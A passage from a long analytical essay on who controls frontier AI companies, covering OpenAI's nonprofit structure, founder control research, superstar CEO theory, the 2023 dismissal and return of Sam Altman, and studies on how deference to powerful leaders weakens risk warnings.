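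Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. He describes it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The people who end up in control may therefore be well qualified to supervise a chief executive but less able to tell whether the chief executive is right about a dangerous model.

### The Foundation's power over OpenAI

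No founder of OpenAI holds a controlling block of votes. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, so his influence has had to come from his position and from other people's confidence in him.

Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC, under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns about 26% of the equity, which in an ordinary company would make it a large minority shareholder. It controls the board because of a special class of stock. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, explains that the nonprofit has the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors, as well as the power to remove them. (This stock is called Class N, the same name Anthropic uses for shares with almost no votes.)

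The Foundation has no shareholders, and its board fills its own vacancies, so its directors answer to no investor. On paper, they can replace the corporation's entire board. But the two boards consist mostly of the same people. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026, the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the corporation's board was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

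The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's power to remove the corporation's directors. A majority of the Foundation's directors can remove a single colleague from the corporation's board, even Altman, but they are unlikely to do so over a decision they have just approved as the corporation's directors. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for people who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

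The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's restructuring on the condition that, within a year, it have at least one more director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain complained that after ten months OpenAI had appointed two new directors and put each of them on both the nonprofit's and the corporation's boards. OpenAI appears to have met the condition later in September, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board. He attends the corporation's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

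Two independent directors can ask awkward questions but can't outvote the rest. OpenAI is reportedly planning a public share sale for 2027 or sooner, which could also change the arrangement, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation's appointment powers would survive. The nonprofit used its legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he returned within days, so control of OpenAI has depended on more than the nonprofit's legal rights.

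### How founders' first choices persist

A founder can shape a company for years without any votes by deciding how it works at the start. Researchers call this imprinting. Early employees join because they like the founder's way of doing things, and they hire people like themselves. Even decisions the founder made quickly soon become very hard to reverse.

The best-known evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, in which James Baron, Michael Hannan, Diane Burton and their colleagues followed nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley, beginning in the mid-1990s. The researchers asked founders how they had originally imagined employing people, and sorted the answers by what would keep employees at the company, how it would choose them and how it would coordinate their work.

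Most companies came close to one of five models:

| Model | Why people stay | How the company chooses them | What coordinates their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for a particular task | Colleagues and culture |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | Fit with its values | Colleagues and culture |
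| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for a particular job | Formal rules |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for a particular task | Direct orders |

These first choices continued to affect companies as they grew. In *Building the Iron Cage* (1999), Hannan, Burton and Baron found that companies whose founders had begun with a bureaucratic model later employed more managers and administrators, relative to their size, than companies whose founders had begun with a commitment model. The founders in the second group had relied on shared values in place of some supervision, and their companies continued to need fewer supervisors.

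In *Labor Pains* (2001), Baron, Hannan and Burton found that more employees left after a company's leaders adopted a different organizational model, and that the extra departures were concentrated among the longest-serving staff. Companies with higher turnover went on to perform worse. Baron and his colleagues suggest that longtime employees became disenchanted because they had joined one kind of company and found themselves working for another. Some of this may have a simpler explanation, since a company in trouble is more likely both to change how it operates and to lose people.

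Burton and Christine Beckman, using the same set of companies, found in *Leaving a Legacy* (2007) that the first person to hold a position shaped what colleagues expected of it. When that person had an unusual background for the role, successors tended to leave sooner, presumably because few people could do the job in the same way.

The companies in these studies were small, and none of them had to decide whether to release a dangerous AI model. Still, the findings suggest that replacing a founder may change much less than a board expects, at least at first. They also suggest a limit on founders' control. A founder who recruits people with a story about safety and then reinterprets it may first lose the longest-serving employees, who are best placed to notice how far the company has moved.

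### Does founder control make companies better?

The most favorable evidence concerns founders who still run their companies. In *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (2009), the economist Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found that founders headed 11% of the largest public companies in the United States. An investor who spread money equally among these founder-led companies from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten the benchmark by 8.3% a year. After Fahlenbrach adjusted for differences in the companies, their chief executives and their industries, the advantage was still 4.4% a year. Founders also spent more on research, buildings and equipment, and were more likely to buy companies in businesses they knew.

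Investors' admiration explains a high share price more easily than it explains high returns. If investors had already admired these founders in 1993, they would have paid more for the shares at the start and earned less from them later. Either investors had underestimated the founders or they became more enthusiastic over the period.

But a founder who still runs one of the country's largest companies has kept her job through many chances to replace her. Less capable founders had often gone by then, or their companies had failed, so Fahlenbrach was comparing some of the country's most successful founders with ordinary chief executives. He also studied whether founders held the job of chief executive, regardless of whether they had a majority of the votes or could be removed at the next board meeting.

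Noam Wasserman found a much less favorable result for founder control among younger companies. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), he analyzed 6,130 American start-ups, measuring control by whether the founder was still chief executive and whether founders still controlled the board. Each additional form of control was associated with a company value 17% to 22% lower. If the two effects multiply, a company whose founder kept both was worth roughly a third less than one whose founder kept neither.

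Wasserman argues that a start-up needs money and skilled people, and those who can supply them want power in return. A founder who refuses to give any up therefore keeps control of a less valuable company. Causation may partly run the other way, because the best investors choose the most promising companies and then insist on board seats. Even so, evidence from 6,130 companies is a useful corrective to stories about a few famous founders.

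Anthropic is an exception to this trade-off. It depends heavily on outside money to pay for computing power, yet its founders gained voting power in the same transaction that brought in the money. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale alongside it. Investors apparently wanted the shares badly enough to accept a permanent minority of the general vote. Wasserman's trade-off seems not to hold when investors want a stake in a company this much, which is also when outsiders have most reason to want a say in its decisions.

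### Should founders' votes expire?

A founder who controls a company but owns little of it bears only a small share of the losses from her mistakes. Suppose she has 5% of the equity and wants to pursue a project that will lose the company $1 billion. Her share of the loss is $50 million, so she comes out ahead if the project is worth more than that to her personally, perhaps in fame or the satisfaction of beating a rival. If she had half of the equity, she would lose $500 million, and the project would be far less attractive.

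In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied dual-class companies in the United States. They found that companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on the profits and less when insiders had more of the votes.

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that these problems get worse with time. A founder may be the best leader for a new company, but technology changes, people age, and the founder's stake usually shrinks as she sells shares. She has little reason to give up control when it stops helping the company, because she enjoys all of its private benefits and bears only part of the cost. Zuckerberg was 28 when Facebook (now Meta) went public, so he could plausibly keep control for half a century. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that special voting rights should expire after a fixed period, such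 as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

Defenders of founder control reply that outside shareholders often can't tell a bad idea from a good one that hasn't worked yet. Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani make this argument in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). An entrepreneur may see value that she cannot prove to anyone else, and if investors could dismiss her whenever they lost patience, she might never start. Bernard Sharfman adds that nobody has to buy the shares. Investors know the terms, can demand a lower price if they dislike those terms, and may reasonably value a founder they trust more than a vote they would seldom use.

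*The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compares dual-class companies with similar companies that had one class of shares. The dual-class companies were worth more when they went public, but the advantage disappeared within six to nine years, so both supporters and critics of dual-class shares can cite the paper. Investors seem to think a founder's control is worth having for a while, which is a better argument for giving dual-class shares an expiry date than for banning them.

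All of these studies measure value to shareholders, and shareholders do not bear most of the harm if an AI model helps someone attack a hospital or build a weapon. Founder control can protect a reckless founder as well as a cautious one. Sharfman's argument is particularly weak here because people who never bought shares did not agree to the terms.

Anthropic's founder share has something like an expiry condition, if Mowshowitz is right that the Trust takes over when enough founders leave. There is no fixed date, however, and the seven founders could stay for decades. Control would then pass to trustees who choose their own successors. Under Bebchuk and Kastiel's proposal, outside shareholders would decide whether the founders keep control.

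## Why a board may be unable to dismiss a leader

Mark Zuckerberg's shareholder votes prevent Meta's directors from dismissing him. Sam Altman had no such votes in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed him on a Friday and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday night. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (Hamdani and Kastiel, 2023) explains how a chief executive with few or no votes can still be very hard to remove.

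### How belief becomes bargaining power

A superstar CEO is a chief executive whom directors and investors believe to be uniquely valuable, which gives the CEO bargaining power because they might leave. In *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Hamdani and Kastiel describe this authority as coming more from charisma than from shareholdings. They exclude founders with a majority of the votes, whose power does not depend on what others think of them. They also take no position on whether superstars are really so valuable; a superstar's power requires only that people believe it, as with Weber's prophets.

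Suppose a chief executive wants to buy a rival company, and an independent director thinks the price is far too high. Investors credit the chief executive's vision for the company's success, so the director first has to wonder whether she is wrong. If she is still sure, she has to consider what happens if the chief executive takes offense and leaves. She may decide that a bad acquisition would harm the company less than losing the chief executive, even if the chief executive never threatened to leave.

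The usual remedy for a weak board is to appoint directors with no ties to the chief executive. That helps when directors approve bad plans because they owe him their seats or income. It helps much less when they believe the company can't do without him.

Shareholders have the same difficulty. Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix and ran it for many years, owned 1.79% of its shares. From 2013 to 2020, majorities of shareholders backed 25 proposals to change how Netflix governed itself. The company ignored them, and shareholders kept re-electing Hastings. They expressed some of their frustration by voting against other directors, six of whom failed to win a majority at least once, but the voting rules let those directors stay. Netflix gave in only in early 2022, after its share price had fallen sharply. At Oracle, a majority voted against Larry Ellison's pay six years in a row but re-elected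 him by wide margins at the same meetings.

Even regulators and judges may hesitate to remove a leader on whom a company depends. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American stock markets, accused Elon Musk of misleading investors by tweeting that he had the money to take Tesla private. Musk settled, though he has since said that he did have the money and settled under duress. He had to give up the chair of Tesla's board but stayed on as chief executive, and Hamdani and Kastiel suggest that this may be because Tesla depended on him. Barring him from the job would have hurt the shareholders the commission was trying to protect.

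Superstar power disappears when investors lose faith in the leader, and it is limited even while they believe. Hamdani and Kastiel argue that if people think a chief executive accounts for 5% of a company's value, the board will tolerate misconduct that costs up to 5% and not much more. John Schnatter founded the pizza chain Papa John's, owned almost 30% of it and starred in its commercials. He resigned as chair in July 2018 after a press report about offensive remarks on a conference call, for which he apologized. The company's shares closed 11% higher that day.

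The ceiling protects investors, but it does little for anyone else. Hamdani and Kastiel expect shareholders to tolerate conduct that harms outsiders if it doesn't reduce the company's value much. Shareholders could easily tolerate a reckless decision to release an AI model for this reason, at least until something went wrong.

### *Tornetta v. Musk*

A Delaware judge, Kathaleen McCormick, used this theory in a ruling on Musk's pay to explain why he counted as a controlling shareholder of Tesla (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). In 2018 Tesla's board had promised him stock options worth up to $55.8 billion if the company grew enough. Musk owned only about 21.9% of Tesla, but McCormick (2024) found in *Tornetta v. Musk* that he had controlled the company for the purposes of this deal, partly because his status as a superstar created a "distortion field" around the board.

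The testimony supported her. The head of the board's pay committee said of Musk and the directors, "We were not on different sides of things." Musk described one reduction in his own demands as "me negotiating against myself." Some directors worried that his other companies would distract him but never asked him to commit a set amount of time to Tesla. Tesla's general counsel, who had been Musk's divorce lawyer, testified that asking would have been "like saying goodbye to Elon."

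McCormick found that Musk had no intention of leaving. He already stood to gain more than $10 billion for every $50 billion that Tesla grew in value, and he had made it clear from the start that he would stay. If she was right, the directors paid an enormous amount to keep a leader who had not threatened to leave.

The directors had a serious defense. Shareholders had given up about 6% of the company in exchange for $600 billion of growth, and 73% of the votes cast by people other than Musk and his brother had favored the plan. Musk later met every target. McCormick canceled the plan, finding that the directors had not tried to prove that it caused the growth and had told shareholders too little about their own ties to Musk.

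In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package and awarded only nominal damages (*In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, 2025). The justices reasoned that Musk had already done six years of work and that canceling his pay couldn't give those years back. They had "varying views" on whether McCormick was right about liability and chose not to decide, so they neither approved nor rejected her finding that a superstar can control a board without a majority of the votes.

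### When dismissal pays

A board that wants to dismiss a superstar has to compare two costs. Suppose that keeping the leader will cost the company 10, in any unit, through bad decisions and lost trust. Suppose also that a mass departure of staff would cost 80, and that the chance of one after a dismissal is p. Dismissal is the cheaper choice only if

p × 80 < 10

which means that p has to be below 12.5%. In general, if K is the cost of keeping the leader and X is the cost of an exodus, the board should dismiss only when p is less than K/X.

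Under this test, directors who put the chance of an exodus at one in seven should keep a leader they are certain is doing harm. If they put it at 50%, they should tolerate any harm below 40. Dismissal also has drawbacks even when everyone stays, such as the search for a successor. If those amount to 4, the board should act only when p, the chance of an exodus, is below (10 − 4)/80, or 7.5%.

The board should be able to reduce the chance of an exodus by naming a respected successor and explaining its decision convincingly, but a rival company offering everyone jobs will raise it. The directors also have to decide whose losses to count. At an ordinary company they would count the shareholders' losses, but OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to a mission of benefiting humanity. A director who thought the chief executive was making a catastrophe more likely might put K far above 10. But if the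 staff would build the same models somewhere with less oversight, an exodus could be worse for humanity than for the shareholders.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

In the autumn of 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were executives. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three directors had left earlier that year, so four votes were enough to remove Altman.

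In *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After he raised his concerns with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, one or more of them asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent the three a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he didn't send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Altman has denied being dishonest.

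Sutskever testified that he got most or all of the 52 pages of screenshots from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo included a claim that Altman had lost his previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behavior. Murati had told Sutskever this based on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has since publicly denied that it fired Altman.

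Another part of the memo concerned the release of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought of the model's safety review process. Sutskever hadn't spoken to Kwon. He testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it, though at the time he had thought he knew. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand reports should lead to further investigation.

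The memo may still have been right. Its screenshots were better evidence than gossip, and Murati later repeated the central complaint under oath. The other directors had their own complaints. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about safety processes. Altman replied that he respectfully but strongly disagreed with her recollection.

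Relations between Altman and Toner were already bad. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic on one point, and Altman wanted her off the board. Sutskever himself thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he once supported asking her to leave. Altman later said he should have handled the matter with more grace and care. The directors had reasons to distrust Altman, but Toner was also fighting him over her seat, and the board had done little to test the written case against him.

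### Five days in November

On Friday, 17 November, the four directors fired Altman on a video call. OpenAI then announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", without giving an example. Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, got almost no warning. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours. Three senior researchers resigned that evening.

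On Saturday Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communication, not to wrongdoing or anything about OpenAI's finances or safety. Employees had almost no information about what Altman had done, and senior colleagues were telling them it wasn't very serious.

The executives told the board in a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Toner later told the *Wall Street Journal* that the board had dismissed Altman to strengthen OpenAI. A nonprofit board might in principle have to let its company fail, but saying so would be very unlikely to reassure the staff.

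That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever didn't know which side had proposed it. He was very unhappy about it but recalled that the other directors were much more open. The talks ended quickly, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles that he couldn't identify.

On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

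On Monday employees published a letter to the board. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and that they "may choose to resign" unless the directors stepped down and Altman and Brockman came back. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Murati, whose name was at the top, and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Employees also had money at stake. Before the crisis, OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

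The board gave way late on Tuesday. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever voted to reinstate Altman. A new board took over, chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo as members. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Nadella was instrumental in Altman's return and in the choice of the new directors. As concessions to the old board, Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.

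The directors had badly misjudged how employees would respond to Altman's dismissal. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected them "to feel strongly either way". By Monday night, so many employees were threatening to quit that reinstatement was much less damaging than the alternative for anyone who wanted OpenAI to survive, even a director who still thought Altman should go.

### How a letter can spread

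The more than 700 signatures may not all have been votes of confidence in Altman. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model in 1978 that shows why. Each person has a threshold, the number of other people who must act before he or she will. Someone with a threshold of zero acts alone, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others.

In a hypothetical company of ten people, a letter circulates demanding the leader's return. Each person needs to see a different number of signatures before signing.

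| Signatures needed first | Why these employees would sign |
|---|---|
| 0 | Believes nobody else can run the company |
| 1 and 2 | Want their share sale to go ahead |
| 3, 4 and 5 | Expect the company to collapse if colleagues leave |
| 6, 7 and 8 | Want to stay with their team |
| 9 | Thinks the board was right, but doesn't want to be the only one left |

The admirer signs the letter first. The employee who needed to see one signature signs next, followed by the employee who needed to see two. This continues until all ten have signed, including the employee who agrees with the board.

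If the employee who needed to see one signature were slightly more cautious and needed two, the admirer would sign, but nobody else would have a low enough threshold to follow. The board would then face one unhappy employee instead of a revolt, even though opinions in the company would be almost the same as before.

For a larger company, let x be the share of employees who have signed so far, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. In each round the new total is

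xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ)

and the letter stops spreading when F(x) = x. A small change in F can move that stopping point from almost nobody to almost everybody. This makes p very hard to estimate in advance. Even a board that knew every employee's opinion of the chief executive could get it wrong, because it would also need to know how each of them would react to the others. It can hardly go around asking, either, if it fears that the chief executive will hear about it.

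Several things would have lowered employees' thresholds for signing the OpenAI letter. They could see the number of signatures growing, Microsoft had promised them jobs, and the words "may choose to resign" did not commit them to leaving. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that she and other directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". If the reports were accurate, the calls could have brought in early signatures, though two men who had just lost their positions would naturally want to tell colleagues their side.

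At least two of the people who signed were clearly not just expressing trust in Altman, since Sutskever had written the memo against him and Murati had supplied most of the material. *Business Insider* reported a few weeks later that some employees had felt pressure to sign, and that few of them actually wanted to work for Microsoft.

The letter may have spread this way, but the result would have looked the same if nearly everyone at the company had adored Altman. Granovetter's basic model also gives every signature equal weight, though a close colleague's name probably counts for more than a stranger's. The directors would have learned much more from a secret ballot, or from a record of who signed when, than from the public letter.

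### The review and the trial

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024, but not the detailed evidence. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

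The reviewers also criticized how the directors had dismissed Altman. They had acted quickly, without warning important partners, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond, and they hadn't expected to destabilize the company. Sutskever later agreed in part, calling the process "rushed" and blaming the board's inexperience.

The WilmerHale review deserves some weight because the investigators had far better access than any outsider, but Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Without the full findings, outsiders can't check whether "a breakdown in trust" was a polite term for dishonesty or for a personal falling-out.

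More evidence emerged in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft came to trial in Oakland, California. Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. He asked the court for money and for the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI argued that he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility.

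Murati's recorded testimony supported the main accusation in Sutskever's memo. She said that Altman was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive, and that she had been worried about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Although she had supplied much of the case against him, she still kept him informed in the days when he was out. In texts shown to the jury, he asked whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

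Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She was also concerned about whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. This complicates WilmerHale's finding on safety, because a director can have no objection to any particular product and still think that safety oversight is impossible if she can't believe the chief executive.

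Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as having testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was unaware of their testimony but disagreed with it, The Mendocino Voice reports. He denied having created a "toxic culture of lying" and called himself "honest and trustworthy", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also accused Musk of having wanted control of OpenAI for himself.

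Molo's side could quote four former colleagues, but their accounts were not all independent, because Sutskever's memo relied heavily on Murati. Some of the witnesses also had interests of their own. Sutskever and Murati had since founded AI companies, though Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI, which would have given him a reason to go easy on it. It is probably fairest to conclude that several senior people sincerely distrusted Altman, and that the public record doesn't settle how often he deceived them.

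The verdict on Musk's claims didn't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, because nobody had asked the court to rule on that. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. It was only an advisory jury, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. Because the ruling was about timing, it left open whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's mission.

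### Charisma, money, fear and mistakes

The share sale is the simplest explanation for the letter. Many employees stood to make more money from it than they had ever had, and Altman's return was the obvious way to save it. But money and charisma are hard to separate here, because the sale depended on investors, who would probably have paid less for OpenAI without Altman. Even an employee who thought him overrated could therefore need him back.

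Fear that OpenAI would collapse explains some behavior that money doesn't. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year. He testified that on that Saturday he wasn't worried about losing his shares, yet within days he had signed the letter and voted for Altman's return. He also said he was sure at the time that destroying OpenAI would not serve its mission. He was recalling his motives two years later, so his account may not be fully accurate. But the fear was reasonable, and it reinforced itself, because employees had less reason to stay if they expected their colleagues to leave.

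The directors' mistakes made both problems worse. They could have prepared a detailed explanation, interviewed the people named in the memo and secured a successor who wanted the job. Instead, employees heard that Altman hadn't been candid but not what he hadn't been candid about, and the interim chief executive's name came first on the letter demanding his return. A better-prepared board might well have kept p low enough for the dismissal to hold.

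The directors rushed and kept quiet partly because Sutskever thought Altman would stop them if he found out. Consulting Microsoft or the senior staff would have meant trusting people who might have told him. A superstar's power can make it difficult to prepare a dismissal carefully, and without that preparation the dismissal is likely to fail. Fear of being stopped excuses the directors' secrecy beforehand much better than their silence afterward.

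The direct evidence for charisma is weaker than the number of signatures suggests. The strongest evidence comes from Friday, when Brockman and three researchers resigned before there was a letter to sign or a job offer from Microsoft. They may have been loyal to Altman or appalled by the board, but they weren't following a crowd. In Granovetter's model, a few people like this can be enough to set off a much larger revolt. Loyalty probably started this one, but most of the people who joined later probably did so because of money and fear.

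Altman's supporters could reasonably object to treating any of this as a failure. Hundreds of people who worked with him preferred him to four directors, and Sutskever testified that he had not had much contact with Toner or McCauley in 2023. It may be a good thing that staff can stop a board from wrecking a company on the basis of an unchecked memo. But the employees knew even less about the accusations than the directors did, and many had a financial interest in the outcome.

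In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, Altman said that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". According to California Insider, he clarified under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

The episode also made it harder for later boards to dismiss Altman. In November 2023 the directors could only guess how employees would react. Directors considering it now know that more than nine in ten employees threatened to leave. The employees know this too, so they have reason to expect one another to make the same threat again. That expectation will protect Altman until enough of them lose faith in him or find someone else they would rather follow.

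## How deference to one person distorts risk assessment

A chief executive the board can't dismiss may still change course if she learns that something is wrong. For that to happen, someone has to notice and report the problem, the chief executive has to take the report seriously, and whoever makes the final decision has to weigh it fairly. Deference can weaken the warning at each stage, and these small losses compound into a larger one.

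Suppose a real warning sign has an 80% chance of getting through each of the four stages. Its chance of affecting the decision is then 41% (0.8⁴). If deference lowers the chance at each stage to 70%, the overall chance falls to 24%. A small change in people's behavior at each stage therefore blocks about two-fifths of the warnings that would have affected the decision.

The evidence of harm is weaker for the first stage, noticing a problem, than for what happens afterward. The charisma experiments did not clearly show that followers of a charismatic speaker are worse at spotting mistakes. A leader may still influence what staff notice by deciding what they look for, since testers told to concentrate on biological weapons will have less time for anything else.

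### When the leader does most of the talking

*When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) tested whether teams share less information when their leader feels powerful. In one experiment, 48 teams of three tried to solve a fictional murder. All three members had the same 45 clues, but the researchers divided another eight among them, so a team was unlikely to find the murderer unless members mentioned what they alone knew. In half the teams, one member wore a name tag that read "LEADER". Before the discussion, some of these leaders wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone, and the others wrote about a trip to the supermarket.

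Nine of the 12 teams whose leader had written about shopping named the right suspect, compared with three of the 12 whose leader had written about power. The leaders who had written about power talked more (42% of the time versus 33%), and their teams learned fewer of the eight clues divided among their members (4.2 versus 5.4).

Writing about power made no clear difference when the writer's name tag didn't say "LEADER". These writers still came across as more domineering than those who had written about shopping, but their teammates didn't let them take over. Tost and her co-authors conclude that teammates fall silent only when a leader both dominates and has a title that makes others put up with it.

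Their other two experiments had similar results. In a simulated climb of Mount Everest, 20 teams of students reached 59% of their goals if the leader had written about power and 76% if not. In a hiring exercise, the best candidate looked bad on the information that every member had. None of the nine teams whose leader had written about power chose that candidate, but five of the nine other teams did. The gap disappeared when the researchers told leaders that every member had something unique to contribute.

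The same thing could happen in a safety review. One tester knows that the last test ended early, and another knows that the model did much better with a new tool. Neither fact is alarming alone, and both testers stay quiet because the chief executive is explaining why the results look fine.

But these are very large effects for a few sentences of writing, and each comparison involved only about 20 teams. The data are also in question, because Harvard concluded that Gino had manipulated data in at least four of her studies and revoked her tenure in May 2025, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). She denies any misconduct. Harvard's conclusion doesn't prove that anything is wrong with these three experiments, but her co-authors said she was involved in collecting the data for all three. They said this to Many Co-Authors, a project that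 traces the data behind her papers and has not vetted their answers. Until an independent team repeats the experiments, they are better evidence of how silence could arise than of how common it is.

### How much advice powerful people take

A warning that reaches the leader may still not change her mind. Researchers measure this by the weight a person puts on advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

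Someone who first guesses 100, learns that an adviser guessed 200, and settles on 120 has given the advice a weight of 0.2. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports an experiment in which 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars from photographs. The participants then wrote about having power, about lacking it or about their recent meals. Finally, they saw another person's estimates and could revise their own. The researchers had made this advice correct to the nearest dollar but did not tell the participants.

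People who had written about power gave this excellent advice a weight of only 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking power and 0.26 for those who had written about meals. The first group was also more confident in its original estimates, which were no more accurate than the other groups'.

Putting little weight on advice can be sensible. If the leader's and the adviser's errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination of their answers gives the advice a weight of

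L² / (L² + A²)

where L is the leader's typical error and A is the adviser's. The best weight is 0.5 if they are equally accurate. If the leader's typical error is half the adviser's, it is 0.2, which is about what the powerful participants used. A founder who really is twice as accurate as her head of safety should therefore listen about as little as they did. The trouble is that they hadn't earned it.

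In another experiment, See and her colleagues gave 126 students real advice of varying quality about tuition fees at seven American universities. Students who had written about power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for those who had written about lacking power. The first group's final answers were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the second. A gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that power made people less accurate.

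A comparison with what each group could have achieved is more convincing. If the students had averaged their own answers with the advice, the powerful students' error would have been about $1,500 smaller and the other students' only about $500 smaller. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Writing about power for a few minutes is not much like running a company, and many findings from such exercises have not held up when other researchers repeated them. But See and her colleagues also surveyed the coworkers of 208 people who were about to start a business degree. People who reported having more power at work took somewhat less advice, according to their coworkers. The link was weak, so we can't infer much about whether a chief executive listens from how powerful she is. Coworkers also tended to rate the people who took advice as better leaders, though they may have rated colleagues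 they liked highly on everything.

Expertise may not protect against this. Tost et al. (2012) suggest that powerful people discount even expert advice, but Gino was reportedly involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, so it has the same problem as the experiments on silence.

### When a group agrees too soon

A group can be more accurate than most of its members because their errors partly cancel. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* recounts how Francis Galton found this at a farmers' fair, where 784 people guessed the weight of an ox and the median guess was remarkably good. But errors cancel only if some people guess too high and others too low.

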